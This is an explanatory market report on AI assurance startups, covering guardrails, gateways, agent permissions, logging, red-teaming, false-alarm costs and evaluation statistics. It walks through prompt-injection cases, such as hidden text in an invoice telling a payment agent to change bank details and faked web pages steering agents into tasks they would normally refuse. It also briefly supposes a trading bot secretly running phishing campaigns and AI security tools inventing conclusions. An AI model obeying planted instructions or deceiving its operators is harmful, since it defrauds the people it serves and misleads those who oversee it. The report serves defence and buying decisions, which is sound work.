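# The startup market for AI assurance technology: what the companies sell, who buys, and how large it may become

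## What is AI assurance technology?

AI assurance technology is the software, hardware and services that organisations buy to manage the risks of artificial intelligence. A bank planning to use a language model to answer customers might pay a security firm to attack the model before launch, then subscribe to a filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs once it is in use. Startups sell much of this, alongside older cybersecurity, software and consulting firms. Governments and investors have begun to measure AI assurance as a separate industry, and their figures depend heavily on what they include.

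### Assurance and assurance technology

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before AI. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Measuring means gathering data and documents about how the system works. Evaluating means judging that evidence against a benchmark, such as a technical standard or a regulator's guidance. Communicating can involve a report, a dashboard or, eventually, a certificate.

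A bias audit is a typical example of AI assurance. If an employer uses a model to shortlist job applicants, the auditor examines the applications and the resulting shortlists to work out whether the model treats some group unfairly. Technical standards supply agreed answers to what counts as bias, how to measure it and how much is acceptable, which the data alone cannot settle. The UK government writes that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". *AI assurance*, a paper by BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, compares the assessor to a financial auditor, who checks a company's accounts independently. Both assess something without changing it, but AI assurance does not have to be done by an independent party. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts checks by the firm that built the system, by the firm that uses it, and by a third-party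 assessor (an organisation that tests or audits a system it neither built nor uses).

Assurance technology is a broader category than AI assurance as the UK government defines it. Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that invests only in this field, defined it in a 2024 market report as the software, hardware and services that enable organisations to better manage risks from AI. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, adopted this definition. The definition covers guardrails, which are filters that check what goes into or comes out of a model and block whatever breaks a rule. The UK government's definition excludes them because they reduce risk without assessing whether the model deserves trust.

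The second definition, Juniper's, also includes technologies that are in their infancy or do not exist yet, as Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways explain, whereas the UK government's portfolio of assurance techniques is drawn from past case studies. Investors in young companies have an obvious reason to prefer the broader definition. In practice the two definitions overlap, since an audit that finds a fault usually leads somebody to fix it, and the UK government lists mitigating risks among the benefits of assurance.

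### Five areas, and a later way of sorting

Working from Juniper's definition, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways divide the field into five areas.

- **Alignment technologies** are techniques for making an AI system pursue the goals of its developers. The danger they address is something like a trading bot that raises its profits by running phishing campaigns without its manager's knowledge. The example nearest to a product is automated alignment research, in which existing AI systems help to develop new alignment techniques.
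- **Security for AI systems and infrastructure** runs from locked enclosures for chips to the AI firewall, which is another name for a guardrail. The firewall sits on the channel through which other software reaches the model and inspects each request and each answer. Its main job is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.
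- **Auditing tools** measure risk or check compliance with rules. One example is software for automated red-teaming, which deliberately tries to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses.
- **Risk-management tools** help an organisation oversee a system while it trains or runs. Observability software, for instance, continuously records a model's inputs, internal states and decisions, so that engineers notice when its behaviour changes.
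- **Digital authentication tools** identify AI-generated content and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A watermark embedded in an image is the familiar product.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wrote in July 2024 that the technologies on their list did not yet exist at scale. Their examples under alignment were mostly lines of research rather than products a customer could buy. One example, work on mathematical guarantees of safety, depended on a £59 million publicly funded programme.

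Since then, sorting the companies by what they sell has become more common. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety*, a June 2026 ranking from a publisher of market reports, divides the field by the failure each product addresses, under headings that include agent security, red-teaming, interpretability and governance. Juniper's current list includes energy, hardware, security, evaluations, guardrails, compliance and insurance. It appears in MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, an advertisement for would-be founders on the site of an AI safety training programme. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts "securing AI" as a separate market.

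Most of the companies fit into four groups. Security companies protect models, applications and agents from attack and misuse. Evaluation companies sell repeatable tests of what a system can do or how it behaves, with a rule for scoring the results. Interpretability companies try to explain how a model produces its outputs by studying its internal activity. The fourth group sells audits, insurance and governance software, which tracks an organisation's AI systems and the rules that apply to them. Interpretability, which the 2024 list placed under auditing, is now a business of its own. Insurance is new since that list, and alignment is no longer a heading. Few customers budget for alignment, and companies that work on it tend to sell something else, such as evaluations or interpretability tools.

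### Content authentication and hardware verification

Two smaller kinds of company fall outside those four groups. Content authentication companies help people tell where a picture, a recording or a message came from. To add a digital signature, the publisher signs the file with a secret key and attaches the result. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since. A forensic watermark puts the identifying information into the image or sound itself, where it is harder to remove. Neither method helps much with a file that was never marked, so a missing signature proves nothing. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways extend the idea to agents, which could carry an ID that a website or a bank would check before dealing with them. Alien Labs works on this problem. DNV, a Norwegian certification company that put $2.5 million into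 Juniper's second fund, describes Alien Labs as building infrastructure to verify the identity of humans and AI agents.

Hardware verification companies sell proof of where or how a model runs. Cloud customers ordinarily have to take both on trust. *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that a standard cloud invoice does not prove which region handled a request, and that a provider could quietly replace a model after somebody had evaluated it. Lucid Computing, a company of about fifteen people founded in December 2024, runs models inside trusted execution environments. These are encrypted regions of a processor, and the hardware can sign a statement about the software running in them. Each time the model answers, Lucid's system issues a cryptographic receipt that records which model ran, on which machine, and what the policy checks found.

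Verifying a chip's location needs a different method, because a chip in a data centre cannot use satellite positioning as a phone does. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and the location-check vendor GeoComply, describes the usual method. A server at a known position sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a private key that nobody can extract, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. An operator can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank where Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways worked, judged a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap.

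Much of the interest comes from US export controls, which restrict where advanced chips may go. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, treats location verification as a key proposal for enforcing them. The chipmaker Nvidia has since acted on its own. In December, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool. This makes location checks normal, but startups may have less to sell because the largest supplier of the chips provides the check itself.

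It is still unclear how far such proof can be trusted. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. The trial tests claims about where the computing happens, how the operator uses it, and which model is loaded. The institute's own team will attack the system using a plan that Lucid does not see beforehand, and the results will be published even if they are bad. Lucid concedes that sixteen chips are far smaller than a frontier cluster, and that its method cannot detect undeclared computing. A receipt also does not show whether the model it names is safe.

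### Disputed boundaries

Security causes the most confusion, because it can mean either securing AI, which is protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, or AI cyber defence, which is using AI to protect ordinary computers and networks. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways put both under security, listing "defensive AI" next to AI firewalls. Geoff Ralston does much the same in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which has invested in Lucid, in the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for agents, and in Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to protect small businesses from digital attacks. There is a case for including Chimera, since attackers use AI too, but a shop that owns no AI could buy its product. That shop would be buying cybersecurity, an industry that Ralston puts at $300 billion. It is better to count securing AI and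 AI cyber defence separately, because including the latter can make an estimate very large without any buyer having made an AI system safer.

Product quality is harder to separate from safety, because one tool often serves both. Software that puts a thousand test questions to a customer-service model can check whether the model quotes the right refund policy, or whether it gives away other customers' addresses. New Market Pitch's leading "AI safety" startups include LMArena, known for comparing models, and Braintrust, which tests AI products in use. Many of their customers presumably just want a better product. The UK government's definition does not distinguish the two purposes, since a system that fails to work as intended is not trustworthy either. Business leaders seem to approach assurance through product quality. In the survey behind *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from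 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 94% were familiar with performance testing and only 35% with red-teaming. Evaluation companies therefore belong in the field, but not all of their sales should be counted as spending on safety.

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. New Market Pitch ranks two of them, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, at the top of its list of AI safety startups. Both present safety as central to their purpose, and Anthropic does a good deal of safety research, but its customers pay for AI itself. Including its sales in the assurance market would turn the total into a measure of demand for AI models. Official statistics have a milder version of this problem. Of the 524 UK suppliers that DSIT counted, it classed an estimated 225 as AI developers and only 84 as specialists in assurance.

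### The money terms

Revenue is what customers pay a company over a period. Annual recurring revenue, the figure startups like to announce, is the yearly income from current subscriptions and excludes one-off work. A company that signs its first customer in December at $10,000 a month can report annual recurring revenue of $120,000 after collecting only $10,000. According to Nexithon Technologies, Lucid earns its money from engineering services and rented computing power, and hopes to turn single projects into repeatable products. Until it does, the engineering work adds to its revenue but not to its recurring revenue.

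Governments often use gross value added instead, which is the value of what firms produce minus the inputs they buy. A firm that bills £10 million and spends £4 million on cloud computing and outside contractors adds £6 million. DSIT's figure of £1.01 billion for the British market is gross value added, so the firms' revenue must be higher. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, repeats the figure as "revenues", an easy mistake because DSIT's own summary doesn't label it as gross value added.

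In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors to raise capital it can spend. The first significant round is usually the seed round, when the company may have little more than a prototype and a few customers. Series A comes next, then Series B and so on. The amount raised reflects investors' hopes for the company and doesn't measure its sales.

A valuation is the price that a round implies for the whole company. Lucid's $13 million seed round of November 2026 is a rare case in which it can be worked out. One investor paid $249,992 for 28,550 shares, or about $8.76 each, and those shares make up 0.24% of the company if the round closes in full. Dividing the payment by the percentage gives roughly $104 million. Nexithon Technologies rightly calls this figure an estimate, since rounding in the 0.24% alone could move it by about $2 million either way. If all $13 million buys shares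 at that price, the new investors will together own about an eighth of the company, which has only just signed its first commercial contracts.

Market size is the total amount buyers spend on a category in a year. It excludes company valuations and funding rounds, and it depends on which companies are counted. Juniper's forecast of $276 billion for 2030 covers assurance technology in the broad sense, while Gartner's forecast covers only securing AI.

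## What do AI security startups sell?

AI security startups sell controls that operate between a person's request to an AI system and what the system does in response. Many of their newest products are for agents, which can move money or delete files when attacked, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a directory that a vendor in the field keeps up to date, listed 457 companies in 14 categories in October 2026. The categories overlap, and the better-known startups tend to sell in several of them.

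To see where each product fits, suppose a clerk at a manufacturing company asks an AI agent to read a supplier's emailed invoice and enter it in the payment system. The agent sends the clerk's request and the invoice to a language model, which another company hosts. The model replies with a next step, such as looking up the supplier's record. The agent carries out the step, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until it has entered the invoice.

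### Discovery and usage control

The manufacturer cannot control an agent it does not know about, and staff often start using AI tools without telling the security team. Discovery products look for these tools. WitnessAI's *Enterprise AI Security and Governance* describes a scan that compares the company's network traffic with a catalogue of thousands of AI applications. Okta, an established company that manages logins, instead records when an employee connects an AI tool to a company account. According to Berthoty's *AI Security Market Report* (2025), Noma connects to a customer's code, cloud and office software and lists the models it finds there.

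Each method misses some AI use. A network scan detects little of what staff do on their own phones, and a catalogue will not include a tool released yesterday. Okta's record only covers accounts that somebody has connected, so it will not show a clerk pasting an invoice into a public chatbot. Finding the tools also does not reduce risk until somebody acts on the list.

Usage control, the next step, sets which AI tools staff may use, for what purpose and with which data. The software usually runs in a browser plug-in or on a proxy, a server that relays the company's traffic, and reads each request before it leaves. Older products searched for keywords and patterns, such as sixteen digits in a row. WitnessAI's *Guide and Govern AI Usage* describes policies based on what the user is trying to do, so a company could allow a chatbot for programming but forbid it for analysing customer records.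 The product can also send a request to a different model or hide sensitive details. In the clerk's case, it might replace the supplier's bank account number with a placeholder before the invoice reaches the outside model.

Usage control relies on a model to infer a user's intention from text, and the model will sometimes be wrong. A card number is easy to recognise, but a paragraph about an unannounced merger looks much like other business prose. Usage control also does little against outsiders, because the clerk is doing nothing wrong and so the request passes.

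Berthoty expected that the older business of stopping staff from pasting secrets into chatbots would be the shortest-lived in the field, because companies had come to trust a few chat services. By June 2025 almost every vendor that had started in that business was moving towards protecting applications as they run. Gartner nevertheless expects usage control to be the fastest-growing part of securing AI in 2027. Both forecasts could be right, because the products now cover agents as well as what staff type into chatbots. *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's main product, which applies the customer's own policy to each prompt an agent receives and each step it takes. If a coding agent tries to open passwords or access keys that it doesn't need for its task, the product can refuse.

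### Gateways

A gateway is a server between the agents and the models and tools they call. Many agents connect to their tools through a common format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a program that offers a tool this way is an MCP server. The clerk's agent might use one MCP server for the mailbox and another for the payment system. Third parties often write these servers, and the agent trusts them while it runs.

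WitnessAI (2026) launched Agentic Control to govern these connections. The product scores each MCP server against published classes of software weakness, and the customer's security team decides which servers and tools to approve. If an agent calls an unapproved server or tool, the product blocks the call before the tool runs. The same rule applies when the agent switches to another model provider. The refusal message does not reveal which rule the agent broke, so an attacker learns less from repeated attempts.

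Checking a tool against a list is quick and predictable, but the check ignores why the agent is using the tool, so an agent could use an approved payment tool to pay a thief. A gateway also misses any call that doesn't pass through it. Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in gateways, which often build on systems they already sell for managing data and connections between programs. Startups are instead entering usage control and application security, which includes guardrails.

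### Prompt injection and guardrails

Now suppose a criminal sent the invoice, and it contains text, invisible to the clerk, instructing the agent to change the supplier's bank details. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The article explains why prompt injection is a harder problem than SQL injection, an older one that it resembles.

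SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form where the site expects something like a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and the criminal's invoice as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by marking the invoice as data or training the model to give their own instructions priority. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

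A guardrail is often a smaller model trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. WitnessAI scans requests before the agent acts on them and responses before a person or another program receives them. HiddenLayer's *Detect and Stop AI Threats at Runtime* describes a similar product that can block an unsafe action or remove sensitive details from it. A version for coding agents runs on the developer's own machine.

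A filter cannot fully remove prompt injection, partly because there are endless ways to word an instruction. A list of forbidden phrases will always be incomplete, and a trained filter recognizes only text that resembles its examples. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a small filter may fail to understand text that the larger model behind it can follow, while a filter as capable as that model makes every request slower and more expensive. Some attacks also have nothing suspicious in their wording. "Please use our new bank account" could be a supplier's ordinary request or the start of a common fraud. To tell which, a filter would need information about whether the supplier has really changed banks.

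Guardrails are still useful, since a company would rather face five attacks than a hundred. David C advises buyers to beware of vendors who claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer those who understand how their products reduce it. By that standard, HiddenLayer overpromises in the title of its page.

### Independent tests of guardrails

Buyers have little independent evidence about the products that startups sell. In March 2026, the security-testing company NSS Labs (2026) wrote that nobody had yet validated guardrail products through independent, standardised tests. NSS Labs was launching its own testing programme, so it had a reason to point out the gap. Researchers have mostly tested guardrail models that anyone can download.

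*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests ten guardrail models from seven organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba, at their default settings. It includes new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks, to see whether the models' scores hold up on unfamiliar material. The paper reports a 57.2% fall in performance on these prompts. It suggests that the guardrails' training data may have contained the public test questions, in which case a high benchmark score partly reflects memorisation. Buyers therefore have reason to ask for results on their own documents.

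Success against one kind of attack does not carry over to another either. *SoK* (2025) mainly compares how well guardrails resist jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model into breaking its maker's rules. It also tests the guardrails based on language models on 203 prompt injections from a public dataset. The injections did not disrupt the guardrails' operation, but the paper calls the guardrails' ability to filter them "modest at best".

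The same study found that a given detection model consistently flagged fewer harmless exchanges when it saw both the request and the answer than when it saw only the request. But the customer has already paid for the answer by the time it is checked. With an agent, the software must also hold the answer back until the check is complete, because the answer may be an instruction to pay somebody.

Contracts are full of clauses that override other clauses, such as "notwithstanding anything to the contrary", so a filter that reacts to commanding language will flag harmless ones. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested off-the-shelf filters on contract review, matching its attack texts with harmless control texts. The paper reports that tests on a public collection of contracts confirmed the filters' limitations. Paid products may do better than the free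 models in these studies, particularly after a vendor has adjusted them to a customer's documents, but so far the evidence for this is mostly the vendors' own claims.

### Permissions, logs and red-teaming

When an attack gets past the filter, the damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that runs under the clerk's login can do whatever the clerk can do, which may include opening files unrelated to invoices. Ordinary security tools are little help because, as Dina (2026) writes in *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*, the agent uses an employee's valid credentials, so a risky action looks approved.

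Identity products give each agent its own identity, with narrow permissions that soon expire. Each time an agent asks for access, Aembit, one of the companies in Prompt Security's directory, considers the identities of both the agent and the person using it, then issues a short-lived credential for that request. Noma sells a map of what each agent can reach. *Noma Security Debuts Agentic Risk Map for AI Agent Security*, in Digital IT News, describes the map as showing the agent's "blast radius". A security team could use it to see that an invoice agent has access to the payroll database, and remove that access.

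David C prefers fixed limits of this kind to filters because ordinary code enforces them and no wording can override them. He recommends that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do, which would not include changing bank details. Aggrete, an open-source gateway in Prompt Security's directory, applies a related rule. It tracks what an agent has read and can stop the agent from writing to other systems after it has read untrusted content.

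Such a rule also blocks much useful work. The clerk's agent has to act on emails from outside the company, so it cannot do its job if reading one removes its access to the payment system. The company could let the agent draft each entry and have the clerk approve any change to bank details, but this would lose some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Permissions also do not prevent misuse within their limits, since an agent with permission to enter invoices can enter a false one.

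Logging products record what agents do. HiddenLayer (2026) sells software that reconstructs an agent's whole session, including the data and tools it used. Investigators can search across sessions for unusual behaviour and turn what they find into blocking rules. Dante's platform compares an agent's instructions with its actions and gives every agent a named human owner. Dante tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI and reported that faked web pages could lead them into tasks they would normally refuse. Its platform then pieced together the agents' actions and identified the person responsible. Dante staged these incidents itself, so the result is better evidence about the agents than about how the platform would perform in a real breach.

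Logs cannot reverse a payment, but they can give early warning of an attack, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine one. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls. AariaSec, a very young company with three pilot customers, goes further by learning each agent's usual tools, timing and data destinations and raising an alarm when they change. It keeps fingerprints of the text instead of the text itself, which avoids building up a second store of confidential data. However, an agent that has just received a new task may look much like a hijacked one.

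Red-teaming comes before all of this, after the company has built the agent but before it releases it. HiddenLayer, Noma and WitnessAI sell software that automatically sends many attacks to the agent in a test environment and checks whether something forbidden happened. This can be easier to judge for an agent than for a chatbot, because the software can check whether the bank details in the test system have changed. HiddenLayer's *Build AI Agents and Applications Fast and Securely* places attack simulation after a scan of the model's files for malicious code. The scan is worth doing if the customer has downloaded the model from the internet.

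A successful attack in testing gives the developers a specific problem to fix. A test that finds no successful attack is much less informative, because it covers only the attacks the software tried against one version of the agent. The result goes out of date when the developers change the model or add a tool, which gives vendors a good argument for selling red-teaming as a subscription.

### The cost of false alarms

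Guardrail vendors often advertise the share of attacks they catch. For a company with many requests and few attacks, the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly flags usually matters more. Suppose the company's agents handle 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 requests sends the security team 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of the alarms are real.

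Catching more attacks would hardly raise the share of flagged requests that are real attacks. A filter that caught all 100 attacks and still flagged 1% of harmless requests would raise that share only to 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate raises it much more, as the table shows for a filter that catches 95 attacks a day.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
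|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 21,998 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.6% | 5,999 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

*GuardrailAgent* (2026), which proposes a new defence against jailbreaks, measured three of these false-alarm rates: 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The new defence's own rate was 1.6%. In attacks on one of the models, it detected 94% of jailbreaks, while the best existing defence detected 72%. It therefore caught more attacks than PromptGuard and Llama Guard 4 but also raised more false alarms. Any filter with an adjustable threshold involves a similar choice, because a stricter setting catches more attacks but also flags more honest requests.

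A company can have a person check each alarm. If a check takes five minutes and an analyst costs $60 an hour, each alarm costs $5. The filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would then need around a hundred analysts and cost about $50,000 a day, or $18 million a year. At 0.1%, it would still cost about $2 million a year. A company is unlikely to pay either sum to find 95 attacks a day, most of which would probably have failed anyway.

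The other possibility is to block every flagged request automatically, so that users bear the consequences of the filter's mistakes. Wrongly refusing one request in a hundred might be tolerable in a chatbot, but it is much worse in an agent, which may need twenty steps to finish a task. If the filter checks every step and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each one, it will interrupt about 18% of these tasks. At 0.1%, it would interrupt about 2%.

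The example is deliberately simple. A public chatbot attracts more attacks than an internal invoice agent, so a larger share of its alarms will be real. False alarms also come in batches, and an analyst who has cleared one supplier's standard contract can clear the next fifty together. A second kind of evidence helps too. If a second check confirms 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones will remain, provided the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two filters reading the same text are unlikely to make independent mistakes. The mistakes are closer to independent when the second check is a record of the agent trying to use a tool it has never needed, which is a good reason for a startup to sell guardrails together with permissions and logs.

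### Prices and adoption

The free models also push startups to sell bundles, because it is hard to charge much for a filter alone when a customer can download one. *Noma Security Platform*, a listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, gives a price of $200,000 for twelve months. This covers finding a company's AI systems, checking their settings, red-teaming, runtime detection and control of agents' access. The price is for one "unit", which the listing does not define, so the real price depends on negotiation. WitnessAI charges per user and per agent, with minimums of 1,000 users and 2,500 agents, according to its AWS Marketplace listing. It charges separately for its model guardrail.

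Those minimums restrict the product to large organisations. Neither price falls when a product raises too many alarms, so the customer carries that risk. On the figures above, $200,000 a year is a tenth of what a company would spend checking the alarms from a filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. A customer who understands this should be willing to pay much more for a filter with few false alarms, and should insist on a trial with its own traffic. A cautious company might first run the guardrail in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. The company would then be paying for a filter that gave it no protection, and adoption figures would not distinguish it from customers whose filters block traffic.

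Few companies have staff to look after such a system. Stanciuc cites research by IANS and Artico Search which found that 65% of firms with revenue of at least $10 billion had somebody leading AI security, but only 18% of them had made it a dedicated role. Vero's chief executive, Elad Tessler, complains that existing products show security teams what is wrong and "leave the work to them". Vero turns a written policy into working controls and keeps them up to date as AI tools change. This saves some labour, although somebody still has to set the policy.

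In Berthoty's mid-2025 poll of security leaders, 8.3% planned to work with a dedicated AI security vendor, 41.9% did not, and about half answered "maybe". Berthoty thought companies adopting AI slowly could reasonably wait for their existing suppliers to add the same features. Startups have the greatest advantage with customers who are already giving agents access to sensitive data.

### AI cyber defence

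AI cyber defence companies sell to the same person, usually the chief information security officer, who is responsible for protecting all of an organisation's computers. Their products use AI to deal with threats that existed long before language models, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and phishing emails.

Kora Security, founded in July 2026, builds and runs AI agents for security teams. *Kora Security launches with $20M to build and run AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes how the company's engineers join the customer's team, pick the most urgent tasks and build an agent for each. Tests then show when an agent's work starts to get worse. Kora says an agent at one customer repaired 502 vulnerabilities in outside software libraries in a few weeks, and the time from detection to repair fell to under six hours. At another, it says, an agent handled 74% of phishing alerts without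 passing them to a person and saved analysts more than 300 hours a week.

The second result directly addresses the problem of false alarms, and it needs the same caution. An agent could close 74% of alerts by ignoring the difficult ones. The hours saved are a benefit only if the agent rarely dismisses a real attack, and the percentage does not show how often that happens.

Corma trains its own models to investigate breaches. They read data from a customer's firewalls, network monitors and other security tools, look for signs of an intruder, and suggest how to repair the damage. Deutscher (2026), in *Corma raises $125M to train cybersecurity-optimized foundation models*, reports a test in which the company asked several general language models to hack a simulated corporate network. The models managed to install a malicious file in 85% of the runs, but later found only 12% of those files. Corma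 takes this as evidence that defenders need specialised models. The gap is striking, but Corma designed the test and sells specialised models itself. In real investigations, a model may also have incomplete evidence, because companies often delete their logs early to save on storage. Berthoty found that AI tools for security teams often looked impressive in demonstrations but gave mixed results in use, and sometimes invented conclusions when important logs were missing.

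AI cyber defence is easier to justify to a buyer than guardrails are. Kora can point to hours saved or to the age of the oldest unpatched weakness, which it says fell from 206 days to 13 at one customer. Its customers commit only after seeing results in their own operations. A guardrail company has to persuade the same buyer that an attack would have succeeded without its product, which is hard to show when nothing happened. A security chief with money for one new product may well choose the one that shortens an existing queue of work, even though it does nothing to make the company's AI safer.

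The distinction is less clear once a security team uses its own agents. An agent that screens for phishing reads messages from attackers all day, and any of them could contain a prompt injection. An agent that repairs software needs permission to change important systems. Buyers of AI cyber defence therefore have new AI systems to secure, which need narrow permissions and good logs just as the invoice agent does. Kora says it logs every action its agents take. Its second line of business is training and evaluating frontier models on real security tasks for AI labs.

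## What do AI evaluation startups sell?

AI evaluation startups sell evidence about how well AI systems work and how they misbehave. Red-teaming software from the security companies produces such evidence when it counts successful attacks, but most evaluations measure ordinary performance, such as how often an agent enters an invoice correctly. Braintrust, Arize and Patronus AI sell tools that companies use to test their own AI products. LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026, ranks models by users' votes. Irregular, Gray Swan and Apollo Research test frontier models for dangerous abilities or misbehaviour.

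### Building an evaluation

The manufacturer with the invoice agent has to decide what counts as a correct entry before it can measure how often the agent gets one right. An entry with the correct amount but the wrong department could count as a success or a failure, depending on whether the accounts team minds the wrong department. *Trustworthy AI Won’t Scale Without A New Quality Playbook*, a post from Forrester, a firm that advises technology buyers, recommends defining good and unsafe behaviour separately for each use. A narrow definition makes a clearer test. For example, BullshitBench, which Arena published in March 2026, covers only whether a model challenges a question with a nonsensical premise. Arena ran it on more than 80 models, and the share of clear challenges ranged from 2% to 91%.

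The next step is to collect tasks. The manufacturer could take 400 past invoices that the clerk entered correctly. These resemble the agent's real work but include few rare cases, such as a bill in two currencies, so the company may write some of those itself. The mix matters because if a quarter of the test invoices are handwritten but only one in fifty real ones is, the score will be a poor guide to the agent's daily work.

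The company then runs the agent on every task, with the same instructions and a fresh copy of the payment system each time. Careful testers run each task more than once, because a language model's output is usually partly random and the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

Grading can follow a rule, such as checking whether the agent's entry matches the clerk's. Rules are cheap and exact but work only when there is a single right answer. If the agent also writes letters to suppliers, somebody has to judge whether each letter is polite and accurate. At five minutes each, 400 letters take a person about 33 hours to grade, which costs about $2,000 at $60 an hour. A team that changes the agent's instructions twenty times a month and regrades the letters each time would spend about $40,000 a month. Many companies therefore have another language model grade each letter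 against written criteria.

### What a score of 85% means

Suppose the agent gets 340 of the 400 invoices right, or 85%. A different 400 invoices would have given a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, treats a test's tasks as a random sample from all the tasks it could have contained. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary between samples. For tasks marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share the system got right and n is the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.85 × 0.15/400), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 81.5% to 88.5%.

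A rival agent that scores 83% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points. This is larger than the two-point gap, so the test doesn't show which agent is better. If the gap stayed at two points, the test would need about 2,600 tasks for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

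When both agents have done the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing them task by task. Suppose both succeed on 310 invoices, both fail on 38, only the first succeeds on 30, and only the second succeeds on 22. Only the 52 invoices where the results differ help decide which agent is better, and a fair coin tossed 52 times would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The buyer still has no good reason to prefer the first agent. But this comparison is more sensitive, with a standard error of 1.8 points, and about 1,250 tasks would be enough to decide which agent is better.

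These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but often they aren't. An agent that misreads one supplier's layout will probably misread all of that supplier's invoices. If the 400 invoices came in tens from 40 suppliers, and the agent always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the test would contain only 40 independent results and its standard error would be 5.6 points. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Repeated runs don't solve this problem, because they only average out the randomness in the model's answers.

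Miller complains that developers usually put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead is statistically significant. A buyer who chooses an agent that scored 85% over one that scored 83%, perhaps at a higher price, may be relying on a difference due to chance.

### Tools for a company's own products

Braintrust's customers are companies whose AI products are already in use. New Market Pitch describes Braintrust's software as a way to find out whether a product got worse after a change to its instructions, model, tools or sources of information. The software records the steps between each request and its answer in a trace. Developers can turn the trace of a failed request into a new test and rerun all the tests before the next release. This is useful because a new instruction that helps a product handle one kind of invoice can easily make it fail on another.

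Arize sells similar testing and monitoring tools. Patronus AI concentrates on testing language models for large companies, including with hostile inputs, while Vijil focuses on making agents more robust. Vijil told customers that the recruitment software company SmartRecruiters had cut its "time-to-trust" by 75%, but the figure is hard to interpret because the measure is Vijil's own. These companies generally charge a subscription that rises with the volume of traces and tests, so their revenue grows with the customer's use of AI, whether or not the product improves.

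The customer still has to define success and collect tasks for the test. Only the manufacturer, for example, knows which invoice errors are expensive. Forrester also expects the startups to face competition from older companies that sell tools for testing ordinary software. Those companies already run their customers' release checks and can add tests of AI models to them. Forrester thinks buyers "will not want two disconnected quality stacks for long", and expects partnerships and acquisitions.

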